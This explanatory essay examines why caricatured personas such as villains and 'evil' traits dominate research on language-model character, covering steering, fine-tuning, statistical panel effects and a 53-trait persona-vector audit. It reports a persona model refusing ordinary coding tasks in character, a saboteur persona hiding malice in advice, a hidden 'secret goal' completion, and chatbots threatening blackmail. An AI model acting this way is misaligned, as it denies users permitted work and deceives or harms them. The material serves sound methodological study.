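# Why caricatured personas dominate findings in research on language-model character

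## What a caricatured persona is and how it enters a study

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pre-training. That writing contains the words of many people, real and fictional, and predicting what they will say next takes some grasp of who they are. A persona is the character a language model speaks as, with its manner, traits and values. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more practically, as a consistent pattern of behaviour that someone can describe briefly in ordinary language, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (eager to flatter and agree).

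Most users only ever meet one persona, the default assistant. This is the helpful character that a chat model shows when nobody asks it to be anyone else. It results from post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers reinforce helpful and accurate answers and discourage harmful ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that the model already learned to simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, the default assistant is the same kind of thing as a pirate persona, and researchers can reasonably hope to learn about one from experiments on the other.

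Experimenters often study exaggerated characters, such as villains, pirates and comedians, or a trait labelled "evil". A company that wants to make its assistant a little warmer is seeking a much subtler change, and results about villains may not apply to it.

### Four ways to set a persona

The simplest way to give a model a persona is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses system prompts to have models play roles as different as a consultant and a leviathan. The prompt can be one line or several paragraphs of biography. It doesn't change the model, so the persona lasts only as long as the prompt is present.

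Examples in the prompt can also establish a persona, without any description of it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method that turned a purely predictive model into a rough assistant. Researchers placed fourteen sample conversations, all showing a helpful assistant, before the user's question. The most likely continuation of such a document is another helpful answer.

Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a chosen set of answers. Mukherjee and colleagues, for instance, trained chat models on unsafe medical advice and then counted their unsafe answers about cooking and home repairs. Character training is fine-tuning that gives the default assistant chosen traits, so that it shows them without being prompted to. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) start from about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease" for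 a humorous assistant, and train the model towards answers that fit them.

Steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it reads and writes. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) average the activations over answers that show a trait, then subtract the average over answers that do not. They call the difference, *v*, a persona vector. While the model writes, they add α*v* to its activations, where α is the steering strength. Increasing α should produce more of the trait.

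The method used to give a model a persona affects how exaggerated the persona is. Maiya and colleagues made the same small model sarcastic by steering and by fine-tuning, then asked each version whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The steered version was sarcastic, but it broke into capital letters and runaway chains of hyphenated words that didn't sound like a person. The fine-tuned version made a dry remark about hours of research in YouTube comments, as a sarcastic person might.

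### From subtle variation to caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) takes its definition of caricature from writing on drawn portraits. A caricature must exaggerate, and the features it exaggerates must be ones that distinguish its subject from others. The paper turns these two criteria into a formal measure of caricature in simulated people. In one example, GPT-4 answered as "a person" on the topic of computers and electronics, and talked about computers. When it answered as a nonbinary person on the same topic, it talked about identity and activism.

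A caricatured persona has traits exaggerated or stylised enough to show in almost every answer. A pirate persona, for example, talks like a pirate whether the user asks about mortgages or bread. With a subtle variation, the model still sounds like an ordinary assistant but is warmer, more cautious, or slower to accept a claim, and a reader might have to compare dozens of answers to notice the difference.

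Many personas fall between these two extremes, such as an assistant that makes a light joke in most replies. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, sorted fifty behaviours along similar lines. They note that pirates and vegan advocates have observable markers in vocabulary and choice of topic, while personality traits such as agreeableness "manifest subtly across diverse situations".

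### Manner and values

How distinctive a persona's manner is and how harmful its values are should be treated as separate questions. The personas that Maiya and colleagues trained include a poetic assistant that speaks in metaphor and rhyme, and a saboteur that hides malice in "helpful" advice. The poet is harmless and recognizable within a sentence, while the saboteur can sound like any other assistant until somebody acts on its advice. A persona's distance from the default assistant does not determine how harmful it is either. Lu and colleagues measured that distance in the model's activations and found an angel and a demon about equally far away, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

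A cartoon villain is both theatrical and malicious. If a model behaves differently while playing one, an experimenter cannot tell from that persona alone which trait is responsible. Comparing a pirate, who is theatrical without being malicious, with a quiet saboteur could separate the two effects.

Maiya and colleagues complain that "evil" personas in the existing literature are often "more akin to a cartoon villain than a realistically malicious agent". They compare two replies to a user who has had enough of their husband. A GPT-4o model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code recommended hiring a hitman as a form of self-care. The saboteur persona asked which parts of the marriage felt most suffocating and suggested considering whether anything justified continuing it. They acknowledge that the comparison is anecdotal, but the second reply is far closer to what a manipulative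 adviser would write, and a reader skimming for evil might well miss it.

Manner can also affect how an observer perceives the character. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the same personality description gave different impressions of personality when the assigned role or style of expression changed. A judge trying to score a model's values may therefore also be scoring its tone.

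### How caricature gets into the results

One way caricatured personas enter a study is that researchers choose them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies sycophancy, a fault that ordinary assistants have in mild forms. Its prompt for eliciting the trait describes Alex, who has "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him" and abandons his opinions at the first sign of disagreement. A colleague who criticizes your draft a little too gently is also sycophantic in the everyday sense, but far less so than Alex.

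Researchers also reuse traits from earlier studies. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects the writing and scoring of short answers, uses the method from the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. Its traits include evil, apathetic, hallucinating and impolite, all taken from that paper. The instruction for evil is to give answers "focusing on harming people and causing suffering", while the one for optimism is quite mild, so the traits on this list differ in how extreme they are. Zeng and colleagues describe the earlier trait lists as small and narrowly chosen.

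A model can also turn a persona into a caricature when the researcher didn't ask for one. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models twelve programming tasks and, as a control, the biography of Linnea, a research librarian. The biography ran to several paragraphs and contained nothing about code or how to behave. Claude Opus nevertheless said in character that it was a librarian and not a software developer in 55 of its 60 answers. Twelve answers contained no code, and the average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 received the same biography and wrote the code without a single disclaimer. Salomon and colleagues noticed the pattern only when they read the answers, so the finding is exploratory, but the difference between the models is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

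Models may do this partly because their training text is rich in stock characters. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the standard example in writing about rogue AI. They find it extremely implausible that training had given the model any such goal, and think it drew on the archetype. Stock villains may also be easier to play. According to *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), models portray villains driven by arrogance or ambition better than deceitful and manipulative ones, so a researcher who asks for a range of villains is likely to get better portrayals of the first kind.

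Models can also flatten personas instead of exaggerating them. In *PersonaWeaver*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) studied thousands of game characters that models had generated and played, with varied occupations, backgrounds and hobbies. Under two existing generation methods, the characters overwhelmingly agreed with the same positive moral norms and answered questions like helpful assistants. A model may exaggerate whatever part of a description is relevant to the task, as it does with "librarian" when asked for code, and fall back on the default assistant for everything else. That would fit both findings, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

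The last way a caricature can enter a study is through judges and filters. To find out how a role appears in a model's activations, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers per role and had a second language model, an LLM judge, label each one as fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing or not role-playing. They discarded the answers labelled not role-playing, and kept a role if either of the other two labels had at least ten answers. This is sensible for their purpose, since an average of activations that included refusals would partly describe the default assistant. But the average therefore describes the role only when it is visible, and in an extreme case it could rest on under one per cent of the answers.

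A yes-or-no judgement has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Mukherjee and colleagues use a judge that labels each coherent answer as consistent with the persona or not. Advice that has become slightly less careful, but is not yet unsafe, therefore counts the same as advice that has not changed.

### Why researchers use extreme personas anyway

One good reason to use caricatured personas is that larger effects take fewer answers to detect. Statisticians express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² observations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. An effect of *d* = 1 takes about 16 answers with the persona and 16 without. An effect of *d* = 0.2 takes about 400 of each, and a study with fifty personas and several models has to collect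 samples of that size many times over.

Extreme personas also make it easy to check that the model took on the intended character. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) describes such a check, in which 193 people talked to a chatbot for three minutes and then had to identify its personality. They identified its attitude correctly 88.6% of the time, with "I am not sure" counted as wrong. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), models prompted to be extroverts or introverts filled in a personality questionnaire ten times each. The extroverts averaged 5.00 on a five-point scale and the introverts 1.27, a difference of *d* = 15.44, where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. The prompt clearly worked, but it produced an extrovert who gives the maximum answer every time, which few human extroverts do.

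Without a check that the model has adopted the persona, a null result is hard to interpret. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) cites evidence that models become worse at playing personas as these grow more complex or nuanced. If a slightly sceptical assistant behaves like the default one, either slight scepticism makes no difference or the model never became sceptical. A pirate persona avoids this ambiguity because it is obvious whether the model has adopted it.

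Sometimes researchers study a harmful persona, such as an unsafe adviser, for its own sake and not as a stand-in for something else. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that otherwise good training data can contain unintended misaligned behaviour, and developers need to predict how far it will spread. This is a reason to give the persona harmful values, but not a theatrical manner.

### What it means for a finding not to carry over

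A result obtained with villain, pirate or "evil" personas may not hold for an assistant that is only a little warmer or more sceptical. The effect could shrink, vanish or change direction.

The librarian experiment contains all of them in one measure, answer length, although none of its personas is a caricature and the model changes in two of the comparisons. One of the other biographies, of a minimalist start-up engineer named Ron, shortened Claude Opus's answers by 30%. It shortened GPT-5.5's by 25%, which was also a smaller effect in standardised terms (*d* = −0.67, compared with −1.15 on Claude Opus). The biography of Maya, a thorough senior engineer, made Claude Opus's answers 16% longer but left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged, at −3%. If Salomon and colleagues had tested only Ron on Claude Opus, they might have reported that an engineer persona makes a model terse.

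A shrunken effect and a vanished one have quite different practical consequences. When an effect shrinks, the original finding was right about the kind of thing that happens, and a larger sample will show it again. Showing that an effect has vanished is harder than it sounds, because researchers can't distinguish no effect from a small one in a small study. They need enough data to estimate how large the effect could still be.

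A change of direction is the worst case, because anyone who extrapolates from the caricature will then adjust in the wrong direction. Such reversals do happen. Bas and Novak cite earlier work on steering that found some concepts to be "anti-steerable", meaning that adding a trait's vector produced less of that trait. Zeng and colleagues' scoring also allows for traits that steering weakens.

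## How the choice of personas changes a measured effect

A finding can also change because researchers chose different personas, even if the model stays the same. Most studies report a summary over a panel, the set of personas or traits they test, and a few exaggerated members can shift the common summaries a lot. Simple formulas give the size of the shift, so a reader can often judge how sensitive a particular finding is to such members.

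### Averages and correlations

Suppose a researcher measures how much each of ten personas raises the rate of harmful answers above that of the default assistant. Two villains raise it by 40 percentage points each, and the other eight personas raise it by 1 point each. The mean effect is (2 × 40 + 8 × 1)/10 = 8.8 points, and the median is 1. A report that personas raise the rate by 8.8 points on average would be correct, but no persona on the panel has an effect close to that size. With four villains and six others, the mean would be 16.6 points.

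If a share *p* of the panel has an average effect *A* and the rest have an average effect *B*, the mean is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. The researcher sets *p* by choosing the personas, and it has no natural value because nobody has a census of the personas that models play. A few villains shift the median less than they shift the mean, but the median would still jump to 40 if six of the ten personas were villains.

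Correlations depend on the panel in a less obvious way. Suppose that a persona's effect *y* rises in a straight line with its distance *x* from the default assistant, so that *y* = *a* + *bx* + *e*, where *e* is scatter unrelated to distance. The correlation *r* reflects how much of the variation in *y* comes from the line and how much from the scatter. If a second researcher picks personas whose distances are *u* times as spread out, the line contributes more variation and the scatter contributes the same amount as before. The correlation becomes

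*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

For an invented case with *r* = 0.2 and *u* = 3, this gives 0.6/√1.32 = 0.52. Distance accounts for 4% of the variation in the narrow panel (*r*²) and 27% in the wide one, although the slope *b* is the same in both. Somebody who expects a correlation of 0.52 among mildly different assistants will overestimate how much distance matters there, because the correlation in the narrow panel is only 0.2.

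Psychologists have long widened the range on purpose by measuring a trait such as extraversion in a large pool of people and then studying only the highest and lowest scorers. Alfred Binet did this in 1900, when he compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues showed in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (2005) that if the relationship is linear, the slope in raw units stays unbiased, but standardised measures such as *r* and *d* come out too large. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters of a bell-shaped distribution makes *u* about 1.36, which turns a correlation of 0.3 into 0.39.

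Preacher and colleagues suspect the same thing happens when experimenters set the variable themselves. Their example is an experiment comparing no distraction with high distraction. Its standardised effect describes those two levels and may not apply to others. An experiment comparing an "evil" system prompt with no prompt has the same design.

Replacing *u* with 1/*u* in the correlation formula also converts a correlation from a wide panel into an estimate for a narrow one, again assuming a straight line. Karl Pearson published a formula of this kind in 1903, but Preacher and colleagues had not seen anyone use it in a recent extreme-groups study. It is easier to report the slope in raw units, such as percentage points of harmful answers per unit of distance.

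### One distant persona

Slopes have their own weakness. When a researcher fits a straight line through *k* personas, some of them pull on it harder than others. Statisticians measure this pull as leverage:

*h*ᵢ = 1/*k* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*ᵢ is the distance of persona *i*, *x̄* is the average distance and the sum runs over the whole panel. If the measured effect of persona *i* rises by one point, the fitted line rises by *h*ᵢ points at that persona's position. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so the average on a panel of ten is 0.2.

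Consider an invented panel with nine personas at distances 1 to 9 and a dragon at distance 30. The average distance is 7.5, and the squared deviations sum to 622.5, of which the dragon contributes 506.25. The dragon's leverage is 0.1 + 506.25/622.5 = 0.91, so the fitted line has to pass close to the dragon's point, whatever value is measured for it.

Now suppose that all nine nearer personas raise harmful answers by exactly 5 points, whatever their distance, and that the dragon raises them by 50. Without the dragon, the fitted slope is zero. Including it raises the slope to 1.63 points per unit of distance and gives a correlation of 0.95, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that harm grows with distance. The fitted line predicts an effect of about 12 points at distance 9 and a slightly negative effect at distance 1, though the true effect at both distances is 5 points.

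Distant personas can still be useful. If the relationship is a straight line, the dragon provides more information about the slope than any other persona in the panel. The variance of the estimated slope is the scatter variance divided by the sum of squared deviations of the personas' distances from their mean, and removing the dragon reduces that sum from 622.5 to 60. But the panel has no personas between distances 9 and 30, so the researcher can't tell a straight line from a sudden jump. Adding three personas at distances of 14, 19 and 24 would help more with this than adding a second dragon.

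### Which axis comes first

Some studies look for the main ways personas differ inside a model. They average the model's activations for each persona, treat each average as a point, and apply principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Readers naturally take the first component to be the most important difference between personas.

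The variation depends on who is on the panel. Suppose a share *p* of the personas lies a distance *D* away from the rest in some direction. The overall average then sits at *pD*, and the gap between the two groups adds

*p*(1 − *p*)² *D*² + (1 − *p*)*p*² *D*² = *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²

to the variance in that direction.

In a hypothetical panel of 100 personas, warmth has a variance of 9. A second direction, at right angles to warmth, runs from ordinary people to fantastical creatures. The variance within each group along this direction is only 1, but the two groups are 10 units apart on average. With two creatures on the panel, the gap adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 100 = 1.96, for a total variance of 2.96, so warmth is the first principal component. With ten creatures, the gap adds 9 and the total is 10, so the fantastical direction comes first, even though the model represents every persona exactly as before.

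The contribution peaks at *p* = 0.5, so a researcher who balances a panel between ordinary and fantastical characters gives this direction the greatest possible advantage. The distance between the two groups matters even more than their relative sizes because it is squared. The same question applies to the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues derived from a particular list of 275 roles. A direction may be real and useful even if its rank is due to the panel. For example, steering along it can test whether it affects behaviour, regardless of its rank.

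### Why more questions cannot replace more personas

Collecting answers from a language model takes little effort, so a researcher can gather thousands from each persona. Writing and checking a new persona takes more work, and panels of personas are often small. Thousands of answers from a few personas are a poor basis for conclusions about a whole class of personas, such as harmful characters in general.

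Suppose the researcher tests *k* personas from the class with *n* questions each. The true effects differ between personas with a standard deviation of *s*ₚ, and single answers vary around their persona's effect with a standard deviation of *s*ₑ. The error variance of the average effect is then about

*s*ₚ²/*k* + *s*ₑ²/(*kn*).

With invented values of *k* = 4, *n* = 1,000, *s*ₚ = 10 and *s*ₑ = 20, the variance is 100/4 + 400/4,000 = 25.1, and the standard error is its square root, 5.0 points. With a million questions per persona, the standard error would still be 5.0. Spreading the original 4,000 answers over forty personas, with a hundred questions each, would reduce the variance to 2.6 and the standard error to 1.6.

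An analyst who treats the four personas as the only ones of interest leaves out *s*ₚ²/*k*. The standard error is then √0.1, or 0.32 points, about a sixteenth of the earlier figure. This smaller error is correct for those four characters but far too small for conclusions about harmful characters in general. Even the formula that includes *s*ₚ²/*k* slightly understates the error, because the questions are also a sample and the formula has no term for differences between them.

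### How psychologists met the same problem

Psychologists have argued about this for some seventy years. Egon Brunswik accused the field of a "double standard", most fully in a 1956 book, according to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022). He objected that experimenters sampled people carefully but generalised freely beyond the particular objects and conditions they had used.

R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits Coleman with raising the argument in 1964 and Herbert Clark with making it famous in a 1973 paper on what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose people read twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. The experimenter wants to conclude something about nouns and verbs in general, but the usual test treats only the readers as a sample, so it can't rule out that these nouns happened to be easy. Clark's remedy was a test, min *F*′, that combines the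 variation between readers with the variation between words.

The choice of test can change whether an effect is significant. Slides by Schuurman (2011) give an example in which an effect was significant across participants and marginal across items, but had *p* = 0.195 on the combined test. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often each test gave a false positive. In extreme cases, the tests that allow for only one source of variation did so at least ten times as often as intended, which would raise a nominal 5% error rate to at least 50%. They also found that min *F*′ errs in the other direction, missing real effects, when the items hardly differ.

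The closest parallel to persona research is in social psychology, where the stimuli are often people. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl criticised experiments that used one man and one woman to study the effect of gender. They argued that such an experiment has a functional sample size of one, however many participants it has, because nobody can separate the effect of gender from the effects of those two people's other traits.

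Their main evidence concerns child witnesses. Some earlier studies had found that mock jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found the reverse. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script. Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and showed each witness to seven jurors. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of being more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which explains why the earlier studies disagreed.

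Using two stimuli per category helps less than one might expect. If children and adults don't differ at all, there is a one-in-three chance that both children will score higher than both adults, or both lower. With enough jurors, that chance difference will be statistically significant. The same calculation applies to two villains and two ordinary personas with a thousand answers each. Wells and Windschitl also describe "diametrical error", a significant result in the opposite direction to the true difference. They put its probability at 10.7% when there is one stimulus per group and the two distributions overlap by half.

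An example that seems typical of a category doesn't necessarily represent it. A researcher comparing rock with classical music might pick the Rolling Stones and Beethoven, but Wells and Windschitl point out that both may be closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. Similarly, a cartoon villain may be closer to the ideal of a harmful persona than to the average one.

Even experts overlook the problem when a paper describes its stimuli by category. Wells and Windschitl sent psychologists an account of a fictional study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions. When the account called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of faculty members objected that the study used only one man and one woman. When it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% objected. Persona papers also usually describe their stimuli by category, writing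 "malicious personas" where they could write "the three characters in our prompts".

Later work turned the complaint into a standard method. Wolsiefer, drawing on Clark and a 2012 paper by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, explains that when an analysis treats stimuli as a fixed factor, its conclusions apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. Treating stimuli as a random factor means modelling them as a sample from a larger set, as researchers already do with people. Westfall, Judd and Kenny then showed in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that the chance of detecting an effect typically does not approach 100% as the number of participants grows without limit. This is because of the stimulus term, which corresponds to the persona term in the formula above.

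They illustrate the danger with the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. Almost all the studies used one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiment with the same set would only have confirmed the error. Persona researchers who reuse "evil" and the other traits from an earlier list run a similar risk. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the criticism to tasks and research sites, and argues that many sweeping claims in psychology have no meaningful connection to the quantities the statistics estimate.

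Some researchers think the rule can go too far. R-bloggers notes that a fixed analysis is not always an error. For example, a company that offers exactly four personas has no larger population to generalize to. Schuurman reports Raaijmakers's argument that carefully matching items between conditions removes much of the bias. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn and two colleagues go further, arguing that for at least sixty years psychologists have chosen stimuli with the wrong aim. They would choose stimuli so that a comparison isolates its intended cause, whether or not those stimuli resemble the ones left out.

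This objection is valid for personas. Testing forty theatrical villains would give a precise average effect without showing whether their theatricality or their malice caused it. But a developer who wants to make an assistant warmer needs to know about an untested persona, and a clean comparison between a pirate and the default assistant doesn't give them that information.

### What extremes are good for

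The main argument for using extreme groups is that they increase power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. By the formula that Preacher and colleagues use, drawing cases only from the top and bottom quarters of a bell-shaped distribution makes the test statistic about 1.36 times as large. A researcher sampling from the full range would need about 86% more cases to match that. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, suggests that the design may be best suited to pilot studies, which look for promising trends in small samples.

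Showing that something can happen is also different from showing that it does. Brauer and Kennedy take this distinction from Douglas Mook in *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to*. They think both kinds of research add to knowledge, but that social psychology has too much of the first kind. An experiment that makes a model harmful by casting it as a villain shows that a persona can have this effect, but the experiment may not resemble anything users do.

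The advantage in power applies when a researcher decides beforehand to spend a fixed budget on extreme cases. A researcher who tests fifty personas and then analyses only the ten most distinctive throws away data and usually loses power. Choosing personas by their pilot scores also distorts the measured effect, because some of them scored high by luck. In a simulation by Preacher and colleagues with a very reliable measure (a test–retest correlation of 0.90), only about 76% of the cases in the top and bottom quarters were still there at the second measurement.

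Most importantly, measuring only the extremes can't show how the effect changes between them. These invented curves give the effect, in percentage points, of a persona at four strengths, and all of them have the same values at both ends.

| Shape of the relationship | Strength 0 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
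| Early plateau | 0 | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| Reversal | 0 | −6 | 4 | 40 |

A study comparing strengths 0 and 10 would find a 40-point effect in every case, but the effect for an assistant at strength 2 could be large, absent or negative. Preacher and colleagues accept that extreme groups can show whether an effect exists and in which direction, but only if the researcher can defend the assumption that the omitted middle follows the same pattern. For personas, that assumption is often the point in dispute.

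### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to state which population of personas a finding is meant to cover. "Characters that a company might give its assistant" and "characters that users request in role-play" require different sets of personas. Ideally, a researcher would write a long list of personas from the chosen population and draw from it at random before seeing any results. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* includes the choice of items among the flexible decisions that can produce false positives, and an early random draw removes most of that flexibility. Printing the full prompts and naming the characters when describing results would help readers notice how few characters were tested.

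Researchers can also write each persona at several intensities, from slightly sarcastic to unbearably so. This fills in the middle columns of the table, and because each character is compared with itself, differences between characters matter less. The steps need checking because they may be uneven, with all of the change coming between "slightly" and "very". Measured distance from the default is a better scale than the adverbs in a prompt. Researchers can test more extreme versions than mild ones as long as they include some mild ones. Preacher and colleagues describe such oversampling as a less drastic alternative to the extreme-groups design that keeps much of its statistical power.

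Researchers can report results by distance band without collecting more data. The ten-persona panel above would then show an effect of 1 point for nearby personas and 40 points for distant ones, instead of a single average of 8.8. Researchers should fix the bands in advance and include enough personas in each to give a stable average.

A leave-one-persona-out check repeats the analysis with each persona removed in turn. It reveals the dragon's influence clearly, because the slope falls from 1.63 to zero when the dragon is removed. The check works less well when two outliers shift the result in the same direction. Removing one of the two villains lowers the mean from 8.8 to only 5.3, while removing both lowers it to 1. Researchers should therefore also leave out whole groups of similar personas, and recompute principal components without them.

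Finally, an analysis can treat personas as a random factor. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* explains how to add stimuli to a statistical model as a second random factor, alongside participants. When every persona receives the same treatment, such as steering, the statistical model should let both the starting level and the effect of the treatment vary between personas. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, found that results generalise best when the model includes all such variation that the design allows.

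On the invented panel of ten, the effects have a standard deviation of 16.4 points across personas. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error of the mean is 5.2 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 21. The average effect of 8.8 is therefore not distinguishable from zero for personas in general, even though thousands of answers would make it look secure. A larger panel would narrow the interval, but a developer usually cares about one new persona rather than the average. With forty personas and *s*ₚ = 10, the average is accurate to within a few points, yet the next persona's effect will typically differ from it by about 10 points. Testing more personas of the same kind cannot reduce that spread, but a measure that predicts which personas have large effects could account for some of it. Distance from the default might be such a measure.

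## Persona vectors: from a few traits to 53

Steering is a good way to test whether exaggerated traits have larger effects than mild ones, because the same procedure can produce a vector for any trait someone can describe. Runjin Chen and four colleagues introduced the procedure in a 2025 paper, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. They applied it to seven traits, most of them faults. In July 2026 Zeng and colleagues applied it to 53 traits, including many that assistants already show, and found that steering barely changed those.

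### From a description to a vector

A researcher starts with the name of a trait and a short description of it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, give the numbers for the steps that follow:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its absence.
2. The model under study answers 20 questions under all ten prompts, which makes 200 answers. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
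3. An LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and again for coherence. The researcher discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour or don't make sense.
4. The researcher computes the persona vector from the remaining answers, as the difference between the two average activations.

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own activations, so the researcher must also choose which layer to steer. Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer and kept the one that worked best.

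The third-step filter described in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* favours visible traits, as Lu and colleagues' filter for roles did. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) kept an answer as an example of a trait only if it scored above 50, so a faintly sarcastic answer would probably be excluded.

Steering weakly with such a vector does not necessarily produce a mild character. Suppose strongly sarcastic answers differ from ordinary ones by *v* = *t* + *c*, where *t* is the sarcasm and *c* is whatever else comes with strong examples, such as capital letters. Steering adds α*v* = α*t* + α*c*, so reducing α shrinks both parts by the same factor. When α is small, α*c* may be too weak to change any words, but that depends on the model and the trait, so researchers have to check.

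### The same few traits

Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Anthropic's summary explains the interest in faults by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users with blackmail in 2023, and xAI's Grok, which briefly identified itself as "MechaHitler". Faults like these are a sensible starting point for a method meant to catch such failures.

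Later papers reused these traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Izawa and colleagues reuse the prompts for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humour, and add two characters, "passionate" and "loser", which are also unsubtle. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all seven. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses sycophancy and hallucination, with the original procedure unmodified. Reuse makes results comparable, but it carries the same risk as the shared stimuli in the risky-shift studies.

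There is some evidence that vectors built from blunt examples can also detect subtler ones. Anthropic reports that Chen and colleagues used their vectors to search a large set of real conversations for training examples likely to make a model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Even after they removed the examples in which an LLM judge detected the trait, training on the highest-scoring ones that remained still increased it. For instance, answers to vaguely worded requests promoted hallucination, although a human reader might find nothing wrong with them. But adding a vector that detects subtle examples wouldn't necessarily produce a subtle character.

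### The 53-trait audit

Zeng and colleagues chose traits from four areas. Nineteen are generic: Chen and colleagues' seven, seven more styles and dispositions such as sarcasm and hyperbole, and the "Big Five" of personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Seventeen, such as empathy and premature reassurance, describe clinicians. Eight, such as patience, describe primary-school teachers, and nine, such as resourcefulness, describe agents that carry out tasks. Each trait has 40 questions suited to its setting. The patience questions, for example, come from an imaginary child who isn't sure whether 30 is bigger than 13.

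They steered two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, at strengths from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Two numbers summarise each trait. The baseline *B* is its average score out of 100 without steering. The gain Δ is the rise in score between strength 0 and strength 2.5, averaged over the layers tested. The labels follow from these:

- A trait is natural if *B* is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if *B* is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores trending upwards in at least one layer.
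- It is intractable if *B* is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the procedure can't produce a usable vector.

| Area | Traits | Qwen3-8B: mean gain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19 | 21.4 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 11.3 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Clinician | 17 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
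| Teaching | 8 | 8.1 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 3.7 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because evil is missing. That model refused to write the examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt.

How steerable Qwen3-8B looks overall depends on how the traits are weighted. The mean gain is (19 × 21.4 + 17 × 18.4 + 8 × 8.1 + 9 × 3.8)/53 = 15.4 points if every trait counts equally, and (21.4 + 18.4 + 8.1 + 3.8)/4 = 12.9 if every area does. It would have been 5.8 if only the 17 teaching and agentic traits had been tested, and 21.4 if only the generic traits had been. For gpt-oss-20b, the four figures in the same order are 8.7, 7.2, 3.0 and 11.3.

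Exaggerated styles ranked highest. Hyperbole gained most in both models, rising 42.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 45.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-8B, the next largest gains were in impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (a clinician taking on a patient's feelings as their own). In gpt-oss-20b, they were in playfulness, excessive validation, sycophancy and over-interpretation. Traits such as respectfulness, peacekeeping and emotional containment ranked lowest.

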